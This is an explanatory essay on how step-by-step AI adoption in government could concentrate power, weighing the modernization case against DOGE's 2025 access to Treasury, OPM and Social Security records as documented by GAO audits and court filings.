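# How routine AI adoption in government could concentrate power step by step

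## What does it mean to say that routine AI adoption could lead to capture?

Governments mostly adopt artificial intelligence (AI) through ordinary administrative acts. An agency gives a technical team access to its records, links two databases, lets software make a class of decisions, cuts jobs that the software seems to make redundant, or signs a contract with a supplier. Officials justify these acts by citing better technology, lower cost or less fraud. This justification, called the modernization rationale, is often a good one.

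The worry is about the combined effect of these acts. State power is hard to misuse partly because there are many checks on it, meaning people, rules or barriers that can stop or expose misuse. Examples include a records officer who asks why someone wants a file, a law that keeps one agency's data from another, a caseworker who refuses an improper order, and an auditor who publishes what went wrong. If enough modernizing steps each remove a check, a small group could gain lasting control of state functions, with nobody in a position to stop it. When many small steps lead to that outcome, it is called incremental capture.

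The question became practical in the United States in 2025, when President Trump created the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) by executive order and its teams gained access to computer systems at several federal agencies. Supporters saw this as an overdue repair of old systems, while critics thought it gave a few people close to the White House the kind of access to government records that the law was meant to prevent.

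### Capture, coups and lawful government

Political scientists have names for the ways democracies decay, and incremental capture overlaps with some of them. *On Democratic Backsliding* (Bermeo, 2016) defines a coup as an illegal attempt by military or other state elites to oust a sitting executive. In an executive coup, an elected leader suspends the constitution. Both are sudden and obvious to everyone. Both had also become rare. Bermeo counted five executive coups in democracies during the 1990s and only one, in Niger, between 2000 and 2013.

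A slower process, which Bermeo calls executive aggrandizement, had become more common. In it, elected leaders weaken the checks on their own power one by one, through legal channels and while claiming a popular mandate. Turkey is one of the main examples. After a 2014 law let the justice minister appoint members of the council that oversees judges, more than 3,000 sitting judges lost their posts within six months. Another law allowed the national intelligence organization to collect data from any entity in the country without a judge's permission. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) judged that the United States showed clear signs of taking the same path in Trump's second term.

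Incremental capture closely resembles this, with two differences. First, Bermeo's cases mainly involve courts, legislatures, the press and election rules, while incremental capture happens through administrative files, software, staffing and contracts. Second, the group that gains control may be the elected leader's own, but it could also be a circle of advisers or a supplier.

Capture can also stop well short of ending democracy. *How to Lose a Constitutional Democracy* (Huq and Ginsburg, 2018) describes "constitutional retrogression", a gradual decay through piecemeal changes, "each perhaps innocuous or even justified in isolation". That description fits incremental capture well. But the paper reserves the term for cases where elections, freedom of speech and association, and the rule of law all decay at once, and expressly distinguishes it from the mere rise of a powerful executive. A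 small group could escape the usual checks inside a benefits agency or a tax office while elections stayed fair and newspapers stayed free. This would be a serious loss, but it would not meet the paper's definition of retrogression.

Regulatory capture, an older and more familiar idea, also differs from incremental capture. In regulatory capture, an industry influences the agency that is supposed to police it, usually from outside, through lobbying, funding and the promise of jobs. The tobacco companies' long campaign to shape public policy is an example. The agency keeps its staff, files and procedures, but its decisions come to serve the industry's interests. In incremental capture, the group gains control of the machinery of government. The two can overlap when a government comes to depend on a single technology company.

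Capture is hardest to distinguish from an elected government directing its own agencies, which is what voters choose a government to do. US law now gives the president broad power to direct agencies. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court held, 6–3, that the president may dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission, a consumer-protection and competition regulator, without showing cause. The majority reasoned that the Constitution places executive power in one person, so officers who exercise it must answer to that person. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the president can now probably dismiss members of dozens of similar commissions at will too, although the Court protected the governors of the Federal Reserve in a separate ruling the same day.

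A president who replaces a regulator's leadership and changes its priorities is therefore using a lawful power, whatever one thinks of the priorities. Congress can still take back powers it gave to an agency, set procedures the agency must follow, or require a quorum or a supermajority before a commission acts. To judge whether an arrangement amounts to capture, we should ask whether people outside the directing group can still find out what it is doing and stop it if it breaks the law, and whether the next government could undo the arrangement. A legal arrangement can still amount to capture, because executive aggrandizement also proceeds by legal means. Concentrated authority does not by itself amount to capture if courts, legislators and auditors can still do their work.

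### Five steps and the checks they touch

Five kinds of administrative act matter most:

1. An access grant is permission for a person or team to view, copy or change the records in a government system, and it may weaken the custodian's power to refuse people who have no good reason to look.
2. Record linkage joins entries about the same person from different databases, and it may remove the separation that kept any one office from seeing most of a person's life.
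3. An automated decision is an eligibility or enforcement decision that software makes or in effect settles, and it may take away the official who could have noticed that the rule did not fit the case.
4. Replacement of staff by AI may remove the people who could refuse an unlawful order, delay it or report it.
5. Reliance on one vendor may cost the government its ability to walk away from a supplier whose terms or conduct it no longer accepts.

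Governments granted access and linked records long before modern AI. AI extends what those two steps make possible, because a handful of people with capable software can search and act on records that would once have required a large office staff.

These steps do not necessarily weaken checks on power. A well-run access grant can leave every check in place, and some of the steps can strengthen one. In 2016, for instance, Congress freed inspectors general, the watchdogs inside federal agencies, from the usual restrictions on matching records across agencies, because comparing databases helps them find fraud and abuse. Matching records can also help the people whom inspectors general are supposed to catch.

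Showing that a channel exists, meaning that a given step would make misuse easier, does not show that anyone intends to use it. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a study of how a few people might seize power with AI, observes that governments may automate to improve services or save money, or because leaders want to replace employees with more loyal systems. These motives can be hard to tell apart from outside. The people who take an early step may also be different from those who benefit later. For example, an official who links two databases for honest reasons leaves them linked for every successor. Evidence about the checks is therefore enough to support a warning about a channel, but an accusation of capture requires evidence about a particular group and what it controls.

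Forethought's scenarios are more extreme. They depend on AI far more capable than the systems of early 2025, able to outdo top human experts in fields such as weapons development and strategic planning. Incremental capture doesn't require AI that advanced, and most of the five steps are possible with software that governments already had.

### Why it matters that states need people

A broader theory underlies the concern about staff and automated decisions. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that states serve their populations partly because they have depended on them for labour, taxes and military service. A state that needs skilled workers has reason to build schools, and one that needs willing taxpayers and soldiers has reason to grant them rights. People visibly steer the state through elections, but the paper suggests that the state's dependence on them may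 matter even more. The state also depends on the people who work for it, since officials interpret the rules they apply, and police officers and soldiers can question or refuse orders.

On this account, AI could end this dependence by supplying the work, revenue and enforcement that people used to supply. Citizens would then lose leverage even if every institution formally remained. They would still vote, and officials would still hold office, but systems that few people could follow or challenge would do more and more of the actual governing. Competition between states, cheaper administration and the appeal of a compliant workforce would be enough to drive this change without anyone planning it.

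Some of this is observation. Most governments rely heavily on their citizens for tax revenue, and studies of front-line officials have documented the judgement that goes into applying a rule. "Rentier states", which live largely on income such as oil revenue, tend to be more autonomous from their citizens than states that must tax them. The claim that dependence *caused* the spread of schooling and political rights, however, is an interpretation of history. It has respectable scholarship behind it, notably the work of the sociologist Charles Tilly, but other causes were at work in the same centuries.

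The rest is argument, because no state has yet been able to do without its people and nobody has seen how one would behave. Kulveit and colleagues concede that the effect of human participation is hard to recognize for this reason. Oil states are only a partial comparison. A government that lives on oil no longer needs its citizens' taxes, but it still needs human clerks, police and soldiers, so we can't learn from its history what happens when that need goes too.

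The theory also has a different end point from incremental capture. Kulveit and colleagues fear that humanity as a whole could lose influence, possibly with no human group in charge. Incremental capture benefits particular people and can happen in a single agency. The mechanism is the same, but at this smaller scale it matters whether the particular people who would have objected are still there.

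### The American order, the Privacy Act and the auditors

On 20 January 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14158, *Establishing and Implementing the President's "Department of Government Efficiency"* (2025), which set up DOGE. The order renamed an existing technology unit, the United States Digital Service, as the United States DOGE Service and placed it in the Executive Office of the President, under an administrator who reports to the White House chief of staff. Despite its name, DOGE was not a department created by Congress. Within the renamed service, the order created a temporary organization that would end on 4 July 2026. It also required every agency head to form a DOGE team of at least four employees within thirty days, typically a team lead, an engineer, a human resources specialist and a lawyer. Agency heads were to choose the team members in consultation with the DOGE administrator.

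The order's stated purpose was to modernize federal technology and software. To that end, it required agency heads to give the White House unit "full and prompt access" to all unclassified agency records and computer systems, "to the maximum extent consistent with law", and required the unit to follow rigorous data protection standards. Another clause cancelled earlier executive orders and regulations that might block this access, to the extent that a president can change them alone.

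Three further orders in February 2025 expanded the agency teams' work to include workforce cuts, deregulation, and contracts and grants, according to GAO's *DOGE* (2026). The temporary organization ended on schedule in July 2026, but the original order did not abolish the wider DOGE Service or the agency teams.

A president cannot repeal a statute by order, so the Privacy Act of 1974 continued to apply. It covers records about citizens and lawful permanent residents that an agency retrieves by name or by an identifier such as a Social Security number. The Justice Department's *Overview of the Privacy Act* (2020) states that an agency may not disclose such a record without the person's written consent unless one of twelve exceptions applies. The ban covers disclosure to other agencies as well as to outsiders.

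The need-to-know exception matters most for DOGE. Under the U.S. Code, an agency may show its records to its own officers and employees if they "have a need for the record" to do their jobs. Whether a DOGE team member qualifies depends on whether that person counts as an employee of the agency that holds the files and whether the job requires those particular files. Judges who applied this test to DOGE reached different answers. There was already some doubt about what counts as a disclosure. Under official guidance from 1975, granting access is enough, but the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., has generally required that someone actually retrieved the record.

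For most disclosures, the Privacy Act requires an agency to record the date, purpose and recipient, and to keep that record for at least five years. It doesn't require this when the agency relies on the need-to-know exception. Other security rules may require access logs, but under the Privacy Act the easiest way for an internal team to get data also leaves the fewest records for an investigator. The penalties are also modest. An official who willfully makes a disclosure knowing that the Act prohibits it commits a misdemeanor, with a fine of up to $5,000. A person harmed by an intentional or willful violation can sue the agency for damages.

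Two kinds of watchdog look into such matters. The first, an inspector general, works inside an agency but has legal protection for independence. There were 70 inspectors general in July 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Inspectors General in the Federal Government*. They hire their own staff, have access to relevant agency records, conduct audits and investigations, and report to both the head of the agency and Congress. A president can remove inspectors general who are presidential appointees, but must inform Congress first.

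The Government Accountability Office (GAO) is outside the executive branch and works for Congress. Congress requests or mandates almost all of GAO's audits but, according to GAO, does not tell it what to find. Both watchdogs make recommendations to agencies, and their audits depend heavily on what the agencies hand over. When GAO asked six agencies which systems their DOGE teams could access, four reported access to more than 23 systems but gave too little information for GAO to determine the extent of that access. The other two, the Small Business Administration and the Department of Veterans Affairs, did not respond.

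## How strong is the case that these changes are ordinary modernization?

DOGE's defenders can first point to the state of the systems its teams entered. The federal government spends more than $100 billion a year on information technology, and agencies usually report that about 80% of this goes to running and maintaining existing systems. That share includes recent systems, so it overstates what obsolete technology costs. But some of the old systems are in poor shape. For GAO's *Information Technology* (2025), auditors asked 24 major agencies which systems they most needed to replace, scored the 69 they named on criteria such as age, security risk and operating cost, and picked the worst 11. These were between 23 and 60 years old. Eight used outdated programming languages, and seven had known security weaknesses. Both Treasury systems on the list depend on COBOL, a language from around 1960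 that fewer and fewer programmers know. The Environmental Protection Agency's system had hardware with security flaws that can't be fixed without replacing the system.

Agencies have been slow to replace such systems. GAO singled out ten in 2019, and agencies had finished replacing three of them by February 2025. Only three of the 11 systems on the newer list had a complete plan, and the Defense and Energy departments had no plan for theirs. GAO had urged the White House budget office nearly a decade earlier to make agencies identify what needed replacing, but the office had still not done so by July 2025. A new president could reasonably conclude that agencies won't modernize by themselves, and that a team with White House backing should be able to inspect a system without months of negotiation.

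Modernization does not save much money quickly, though. By June 2025, the federal government's central fund for replacing old systems had put about $1.03 billion into 68 projects. GAO's *Technology Modernization Fund* (2026) reports that 24 of these projects were expected to save a total of $1.06 billion but had saved only $13.5 million so far. Almost all the rest is expected in fiscal year 2027 or later, and it may not arrive. Of the six completed projects that were expected to save money, four missed their targets. More than half of the 68 projects had other aims, such as better security, and were never expected to save money. The risk that an old system will fail or let in an attacker is a better reason to replace it than the prospect of early savings.

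Slow service is another complaint, and other countries share it. Gareth Davies, head of the UK's National Audit Office, told Parliament in 2026 that "too many public services remain difficult to use", as reported in Government Transformation's *NAO chief urges Whitehall to pair AI with cost transparency* (2026). Delay also hurts people, since someone who waits months for a disability decision gains nothing from the careful procedure that causes the wait. The UK government believes that digital technology could bring gains of up to £45 billion a year, £36 billion of it from simplifying and automating services, according to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Public Sector* (2026). That is an estimate, and nobody has yet measured gains on that scale.

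### Improper payments and separate databases

Elon Musk, the technology entrepreneur who led DOGE in early 2025, made a more specific argument for access. As Rogelberg (2026) reports in *Judge*, Musk told Fox News in February 2025 that government databases "don't talk to each other" and that this was "the biggest vulnerability for fraud". His remedy was to reconcile the databases, which he called painful homework that had to be done.

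This case has some merit. A pension office might keep paying a man who died in March because only another agency has a record of his death. Even a careful pension office can't catch that mistake from its own records, but a simple comparison of the two agencies' lists would.

The sums at stake are also large. Federal agencies estimated $186 billion in improper payments for fiscal year 2025, the latest year available, according to GAO's *Improper Payments*. Their estimates since 2003 add up to about $3 trillion. These totals cover any payment that, under the rules that apply, an agency should not have made or made in the wrong amount, including underpayments. Fraud, which requires deliberate deception, is only one of the causes.

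| Type of improper payment | Estimate for 2025 | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Overpayment | $153.1 billion | The recipient got more than was due |
| Unknown | $14.3 billion | Missing paperwork means the agency cannot tell whether the payment was right |
| Underpayment | $10.0 billion | The recipient got less than was due |
| Technically improper | $8.4 billion | The right person got the right amount, but the agency broke a rule in paying it |

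Overpayments include honest mistakes by claimants and officials as well as fraud. The total leaves out some programs at high risk of error, such as the main cash welfare program for poor families, and auditors have found some agencies' estimates unreliable, so the true figure could be considerably higher. The increase of $24 billion over the previous year came largely from programs that had not reported an estimate the year before, so it doesn't show that fraud is growing. One of these programs, a pandemic grant scheme for closed theatres and other venues, accounted for $10.1 billion.

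These totals do not show how much money the government would have saved by comparing databases. Social Security's list of deaths is a useful test because it is close to what Musk described. Under a pilot program, Social Security shared the list with Do Not Pay, a Treasury service that agencies use to check recipients. In February 2026 a new law made the arrangement permanent, as GAO had recommended four years earlier. GAO expects this to save millions of dollars a year, which is well worth having for such a simple check but is a tiny fraction of $186 billion.

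Larger changes have come from inside single programs. Estimated improper payments in Medicare's traditional program, which covers mainly older people, fell by $2.9 billion in 2025. The health department credited tighter advance checks on whether treatments met the rules, though part of the fall could be sampling error. In Medicaid, the program for people on low incomes, the estimate rose by $6.3 billion. The department blamed mistakes in rechecking eligibility and screening providers after pandemic rules ended. Better access to income or address records might have prevented some of those mistakes. So Musk identified a real weakness, but the evidence doesn't show that it is the biggest one.

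### The voters' choice

Supporters also argue that these changes have a democratic mandate. Trump promised a government efficiency commission during the 2024 campaign, won, and set one up. According to GAO's *DOGE Wall of Receipts* (2026), an audit of DOGE's savings claims, the president told agencies to create DOGE teams "to assist in carrying out administration priorities". On this view, an unelected career official who keeps such a team out of a system is overruling the electorate, and an administration that cannot see what its agencies do can hardly direct them.

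A president's electoral mandate is a good argument for letting the president set priorities, replace agency leaders and insist on speed. It is a much weaker basis for deciding who should read which files. Voters also elected the Congresses that passed and kept the Privacy Act, and a mandate to cut waste doesn't establish whether a particular engineer needs a particular person's medical history. An official who asks what the access is for may delay the administration's policy a little, but does not overturn it.

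### What AI assistants saved in trials

The UK has published some of the most detailed evidence on AI tools in government offices. The largest trial is the Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025). Between September and December 2024, 20,000 officials in 12 organizations received Copilot, an AI assistant inside Microsoft's office software that drafts text, summarizes meetings and searches documents. Users reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day, about 6% of a standard working day, and 82% did not want to give the tool up. But the time saving is based on a survey in which 7,115 users picked a range such as "more than an hour". Nobody timed the work, and the trial had no comparison group.

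The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which runs benefits and pensions, used a better design. DWP (2026) compared survey answers from 1,716 Copilot users with those of 2,535 colleagues without it, adjusting for differences in job, background and enthusiasm for AI. It estimated that Copilot saved users 19 minutes a day. The answers were still self-reported. Most users had volunteered or been nominated by colleagues, so they may have differed from the comparison group in ways the adjustment missed. The department also had no measurements from before the trial. All the users worked in central offices, so the trial offers no evidence about staff who deal with claimants in jobcentres.

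The Department for Business and Trade's *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025) gives a less favorable picture. Staff kept a diary of the tasks they used Copilot for and estimated how long each would have taken without it. The researchers then counted time as lost if nobody used the result, or if the person had done the task only because Copilot was there. This correction cut the average saving on a data analysis task from 2 hours to 0.6, while drafting a document still saved 1.3 hours. Scheduling meetings took longer with Copilot.

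The department's researchers also watched a few people work, six with Copilot and five without. The Copilot users summarized reports more accurately and took under 13 minutes on average, compared with more than 41 for the others. In a spreadsheet exercise, the Copilot users were slower and made more mistakes. With so few people, differences in individual skill could explain either result. The researchers found no robust evidence that the time saved had raised the department's productivity, although they had collected little data on that question.

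Programmers reported saving more time, an average of 56 minutes a day, in a trial of AI coding assistants with over 1,000 technical staff across 50 UK public bodies (Markson, 2025, *Cross-government AI trial finds daily 56-minute time-saving per official*). This is directly relevant to the problem of old systems, which programmers have to replace.

In May 2026 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies AI and society, warned that the evidence that AI raises productivity in the public sector is often weak. Most studies look narrowly at saved time or reduced costs, according to Eichler (2026) in *Policymakers urged to scrutinise AI productivity claims*. A minute saved on an email matters to the public only if someone uses it to do something useful. However, the office trials tested tools from late 2024 and early 2025. AI has improved a great deal since then, and the poor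 spreadsheet results in particular may no longer hold. The trials are reasonable evidence that AI assistants help office staff a little, and probably a lower bound on what current tools can do for them, but they provide almost no evidence about whether software can take over an official's decisions.

### What DOGE saved

By July 2026, DOGE's Wall of Receipts website listed $215 billion in claimed savings. About $110 billion of this came from ending contracts, grants and leases. The other $105 billion came from categories such as staff cuts and changes to programs and regulations, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog group. GAO audited the $110 billion and found serious problems in every part of it.

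The contracts alone accounted for $61 billion of the claimed savings. DOGE listed all of them as terminated, but GAO found no termination for contracts that made up $27.4 billion of that total. Agencies had trimmed some of these contracts instead. State Department officials also told GAO that, after the staff cuts at the foreign aid agency USAID, nobody had recorded the termination of several thousand contracts. GAO judged that this might slightly overstate the unterminated share of the savings. DOGE's stated formula was also generous, because it took the most a contract could ever cost and subtracted only what the agency had already committed. If a contract could run to $100 million and the agency had committed $40 million, ending it would count as a saving of $60 million, even if the agency had never meant to spend the rest. GAO could confirm that DOGE had followed this formula for only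 about a quarter of the claimed contract savings.

GAO also examined 21 contracts in detail. DOGE claimed savings of $5.7 billion on two of them. One of those claims was $1.7 billion for computer support at military hospitals and clinics, but the Defense Department had persuaded DOGE not to end that contract, and it was unchanged. Across all 21 contracts, agencies had released $77.8 million that they could now save or spend elsewhere. About $50 million of that came from an expiring COVID-19 testing contract for which DOGE had claimed no savings. GAO did not choose the sample to represent all contracts, so we can't scale these figures up, but they show how far a claim could be from the money released.

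Several of the cuts targeted modernization projects. DOGE claimed $4 billion in savings from an Air Force program to update computer networks at its bases. The Air Force had lowered the program's spending limit by $3.75 billion, and an official said it could raise the limit again if needed. The Air Force also cut more than $28 million from a contract to modernize a security agency's financial systems. It later gave the same company a $27.4 million contract, without competition, to complete the same work.

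GAO could not verify how DOGE had calculated 96% of the $49 billion it claimed to have saved on grants. The lease savings were small, and some came from leases that agencies were already ending when DOGE began (108 of 264). DOGE did not answer GAO's questions.

Broader figures are no more encouraging. Federal commitments on contracts, grants and leases rose 3.5%, from $1,971 billion in fiscal year 2024 to $2,040 billion in 2025. This does not prove that DOGE saved nothing, because it existed for only about eight months of the later year and spending might have grown faster without it. Staff numbers did fall sharply, by about 300,000 government workers according to Rogelberg, who cites the Cato Institute. Cato, a libertarian think tank, called this the largest peacetime workforce cut and found that spending kept rising anyway. Douglas O'Donnell, a former acting head of the tax agency, has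 warned that the cuts will make it harder for the government to use new technology to become more efficient.

Exaggerated savings weaken the argument that DOGE's results justified its methods, but they are common in politics and are not evidence of capture. Most of the itemized savings also had little to do with personal records. To cancel a contract, an official needs to know what the government is buying, from whom and at what price. Much of this information is public, which is how GAO could check the claims after DOGE refused to help.

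### How much access and automation modernization needs

Replacing an old system can justify very deep access. Engineers have to study its code and data structure, and although they can do much of their testing on invented records, someone eventually has to move every real record to the new system. A few people may therefore temporarily need to read and change everything in the system. This supports giving named people access for a particular project until the work ends. It does not explain why one team would need personal records at many agencies at once. In October 2026 a federal judge found that modernization did not explain DOGE's access at the government's personnel agency, as FedScoop reported in *OPM illegally shared millions of employee records with DOGE, federal judge rules* (2026).

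Routine payment checks usually don't require a combined database. To stop a pension to someone who has died, the pension office only needs to check whether that person is on the list of deaths. Agencies can answer such questions while keeping their own files, as they do in Estonia. Looking for unknown kinds of fraud is harder because investigators often can't tell in advance which records will matter, so they have a fair claim to search widely. But inspectors general can already match records for this purpose. The fraud argument therefore supports narrow record linkage for routine checks and broader searches by independent investigators. A permanent combined database under political control would need a separate justification.

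AI assistants need no new access. Copilot can open only the files its user could already open, although the Government Digital Service warned that Copilot's searches may reveal files the user should never have been able to see. An agency may have to tighten its permissions before adopting such a tool.

The evidence for automated decisions and for replacing staff is much thinner. *Copilot trial* (Markson, 2026) notes that officials in the DWP trial did not use Copilot to make decisions or replace anyone. A saving of 19 minutes a day would not justify large job cuts. Software can reasonably flag a payment to someone on the list of deaths, but an official should confirm the death before the money stops, since a false match could cut off a living person's income.

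A government can modernize its technology without depending on one vendor. Of the contract money that GAO examined in the federal modernization fund, agencies awarded 96% through competition.

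## What access did DOGE obtain in 2025, and what happened to the data?

DOGE teams gained access to federal systems that hold payment files, personnel records, Medicare patients' details and Social Security numbers. What is known about their activities varies by agency. At the Treasury, auditors checked computer logs and found one file that a DOGE employee had shared improperly, but no sign that the employee had altered a payment. The Social Security Administration has admitted that DOGE staff shared data through an unapproved outside server, but it can't tell which data. Several other agencies gave auditors too little information to establish what the DOGE teams there could see or do.

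### What an access grant allows

Access to a government system can mean very different things. Permission to view records lets a person read them. Permission to copy, print or export records lets a person take them out of the agency's control. Permission to change records is more dangerous still, because in a payment system it can let a person alter how much someone receives. An administrator can usually create accounts and decide what each user can do.

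In April 2025, the National Labor Relations Board, which handles disputes over unfair labor practices, prepared accounts for two DOGE staff in a system of personnel folders. According to GAO's *Department of Government Efficiency* (2026), an audit of the board, one account let its holder search, view, print and download documents, but not change anything. The other let its holder edit user profiles, create new accounts, set other employees' permissions and purge documents.

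Read-only access is a meaningful limit, but it protects the accuracy of records much better than their secrecy. Someone who can read a database can often copy it, and closing their account doesn't delete the copy. A system's source code contains no personal records, but it shows how the system works, which helps both engineers repairing it and attackers trying to fool it.

Agencies can limit these powers in several ways. Narrow permissions give people only the access their job requires, which limits the damage from both malice and mistakes. Logs record which account did what and when, so investigators can reconstruct events later, but they are of little use if people work through someone else's account or if the data have moved to a machine the agency doesn't monitor. Security training and signed rules of conduct make it harder for someone who mishandles records to claim they didn't know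 the rules.

### Treasury's payment systems

The Treasury's Bureau of the Fiscal Service makes payments for most federal agencies, including tax refunds, benefits and salaries. An agency decides whom to pay and certifies a list, which the bureau's systems process and send to the Federal Reserve. GAO's *Department of Government Efficiency* (2026), a separate audit with the same main title, examined DOGE's access to these systems between 20 January and 11 April 2025. A court order kept the Treasury's DOGE team out for most of that time, starting on 8 February, so the relevant events took place in under three weeks.

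Two DOGE employees, whom GAO calls A and B, had access. Employee A had no account in the payment systems, but could ask bureau staff to open any of them and show particular data. The bureau calls this "over the shoulder" access. Because the logs recorded only the staff member at the keyboard, the bureau can't say which systems employee A saw. GAO is still trying to find out.

Employee B had a bureau laptop and could view, copy and print data from three systems. Agencies use the first to create and certify payment files, the second checks those files and groups the payments, and the third produces reports. The first two contained personal information. Employee B could also read copies of the source code for three systems, including one that grant recipients use to draw their money. The bureau ended all this access on 6 February, the day employee B resigned.

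For about a day, employee B's account also had permission to create, change and delete data in the system where agencies certify payments. Officials told GAO this was a mistake. The access request had switched several times between read-only and "read/write" and ended as "read/write", which confused the administrator who set up the account. The bureau corrected the permission on 1 February, and officials said employee B did not receive login details until 5 February. GAO found no evidence that employee B had changed any data, so the audit does not support the fear that DOGE staff might tamper with Treasury payments. But the bureau had no process for checking that the access it granted matched the access it had approved.

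Officials gave two reasons for the access. The team was studying how money flows through the payment systems to find efficiencies, and it was identifying foreign aid payments that a presidential order on aid might affect so that the State Department could review them. Only the first is ordinary modernization work. The second shows how reading payment files can help an administration decide which payments to question.

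GAO also checked whether the bureau had applied 14 security controls from federal guidance to employee B. The Treasury had classed employee B's job as one whose holder could do "inestimable damage" to national security. The bureau had fully implemented five of the controls and partly implemented seven. Another did not apply because the team had not changed any systems. The bureau had not implemented the last, a signed agreement to follow the security rules. Bureau officials had assumed that employee B had signed it, since staff were supposed to sign before receiving a laptop. Employee B also left without completing the required security training, for which the bureau allowed 60 days. Officials said they had given a briefing instead, but could not document what it covered.

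The one clear breach came on 30 January. Employee A had asked a bureau employee for a spreadsheet of payments by USAID, the foreign aid agency, and emailed it to employee B. The spreadsheet listed the names of more than 350 people and the amounts USAID had paid them over three days. Employee B then sent it, without the required approval, to two DOGE team members at the General Services Administration, which handles federal property and purchasing. The file's password was in the same email. The bureau considered the risk low because the file contained no Social Security numbers, addresses or dates of birth. The bureau could not show GAO whether its privacy officer had agreed, because the conversation was by phone and the officer had since retired.

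The bureau discovered the email only when it examined employee B's laptop after the resignation. Its monitoring software checked mainly for personal information leaving the federal government, and its daily reports on outgoing email omitted messages to other agencies. Treasury lawyers told GAO that checking every such message would be infeasible because the bureau's staff send so much payment data. That is reasonable for an ordinary office, but DOGE had teams in many agencies at once, so one team could send a file to another through interagency email that the bureau didn't monitor.

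Some controls worked. The laptop blocked unauthorized software, and when employee B connected a removable storage device, it blocked access to the device. GAO could not determine whether employee B had meant to do anything improper with the device, and neither DOGE employee had answered its requests for an interview. The bureau agreed with three of GAO's six recommendations and took no clear position on the others. According to GAO, the bureau had implemented none of the six by September 2026. GAO is still auditing the access DOGE had to Treasury systems after 11 April 2025.

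### Personnel, health and finance records

DOGE staff based at the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's central human resources agency, obtained access to its records, which cover millions of federal workers. In October 2026 a federal judge ruled that OPM had shared them illegally. Other agencies use OPM's systems to store employment records, hire staff and appraise their performance, so a breach there can affect workers across the government.

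OPM had earlier tried to end the lawsuit by arguing that the problem was over. According to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Administration Must Face Lawsuit Over DOGE Data Access*, the agency said that only five DOGE staff still worked there, that none of them could now see the workers' data, and that it had adopted permanent security measures the judge had required. These steps reduce the risk of future misuse, but they don't show what the staff read in early 2025 or whether anyone kept a copy.

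Another lawsuit revealed details about DOGE's access at the health and labor departments. The Department of Health and Human Services gave DOGE staff access to Medicare patients' names, Social Security numbers and clinical information, according to Bloomberg Law's *DOGE Data Access Lawsuit Shifts to Fight Over Employment Status*. Judge John Bates wrote that such information fell outside the purpose the president's orders gave DOGE. The Labor Department gave DOGE access to its financial management system, which held employees' Social Security numbers and information about contractors. It said no DOGE staff remained there by autumn 2025, while the health department said its DOGE work was continuing.

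These disclosures show what DOGE staff could access, but not whether anyone read a particular patient's file or used it improperly. An investigator would need logs like those GAO examined at the Treasury to establish that.

### What Social Security has admitted

Social Security's records include the Numident, a database with an entry for every Social Security number ever issued. The agency said its DOGE team's main task was to detect fraud, waste and abuse. The public employees' union AFSCME and other groups sued to stop the team's access, and on 20 March 2025 Judge Ellen Hollander issued a temporary restraining order. Four days later, the acting head of the agency declared that it had revoked the team's access to personal information.

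In January 2026, Justice Department lawyers filed a notice with the court correcting errors in the government's earlier account. Swift (2026), a lawyer for the groups that had sued, forwarded the notice to the appeals court. Social Security had reviewed records it obtained in or after October 2025 and found conduct that might have broken its own policies or the judge's order. The agency said it had believed its earlier statements when it made them. The notice is an admission by one side in a lawsuit, based on that side's own review, so it is good evidence that these events happened but may not cover everything that did.

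In the most serious security lapse, members of the DOGE team used links to share data through Cloudflare, an outside internet services company, from 7 to 17 March 2025. Social Security had not approved Cloudflare for storing its data and did not know about the sharing until the later review. The agency could not determine what the team had shared or whether the data were still on Cloudflare's server.

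On 3 March 2025 a member of the team also emailed an encrypted file to the Department of Homeland Security, copying in Steve Davis, a senior adviser at DOGE's White House unit, and a DOGE-affiliated employee at the Labor Department. Social Security has been unable to open the file. The agency believes it held the names and addresses of about 1,000 people, based on the text of the email and what the agency had approved for release to Homeland Security. Nobody has established whether Davis or the Labor Department employee had the password. DOGE staff at other agencies also received the Treasury spreadsheet of personal records by email.

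The notice also reported that in March 2025 a political advocacy group, which it did not name, asked two members of the DOGE team to analyze state voter rolls the group had acquired. The group's stated aim was to find evidence of voter fraud and overturn election results in certain states. One team member signed a "Voter Data Agreement" as a Social Security employee and sent it to the group on 24 March, the same day the agency certified that it had cut off the team's access to personal records. The agreement never went through the agency's procedures for exchanging data. According to the notice, there was no evidence that any employee outside the team knew about the agreement at the time, and the agency learned of it only in November 2025.

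It is less clear what happened after the signing. Emails suggested that the group might have asked the team to match Social Security data against the voter rolls, but the agency had seen no evidence that the group received any data. In late December 2025, the agency referred the matter to the Office of Special Counsel, which enforces the Hatch Act's limits on political activity by federal employees. Even if the group received no data, a member of a team whose stated purpose was to find fraud in Social Security had agreed to help a political group with its own project. This is an example of attempted function creep, the use of a system for purposes beyond the one that justified it.

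Other corrections concerned the team's access to data. One team member had searched the Numident on the morning of 24 March, most recently at about 9:30, before the agency ended the team's access at around noon. Some members also had access to systems that the agency had left out of its earlier list. These included employee records, a shared workspace for exchanging data and a tool that could connect to other data sources.

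Social Security also granted two new permissions after the judge's order. One covered ten sets of records and lasted a week, and the employee never used it to view personal information. The other, for a call center system, lasted from 9 April to 11 June. In January 2026 the agency did not know whether the person with this access had viewed personal information, and by April the government's position was that there was no evidence of it.

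According to the corrections, the agency's logs showed to within minutes when someone last searched the Numident, because the search took place on its own system, but the agency could say almost nothing about the files on Cloudflare. One of its officials had told the court in March 2025 that the agency controlled and tracked access to all its systems and records. The agency still considered that statement accurate in January 2026, but tracking access to a system doesn't help much once someone has taken the data elsewhere.

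Government lawyers wrote in the Social Security Administration's *Defendants’ Motion to Rescind or Stay Court’s April 14 Order* (2026) that the agency no longer had a DOGE team and that all its members had left. They argued that this made the case moot, and that the lawsuit had challenged the original grant of access, not any later misuse. They also repeated that the agency had seen no evidence that the advocacy group obtained its data. Judge Hollander had allowed the groups to seek documents and testimony from the government, and refused to withdraw that permission in an *Order* (2026) of 26 June.

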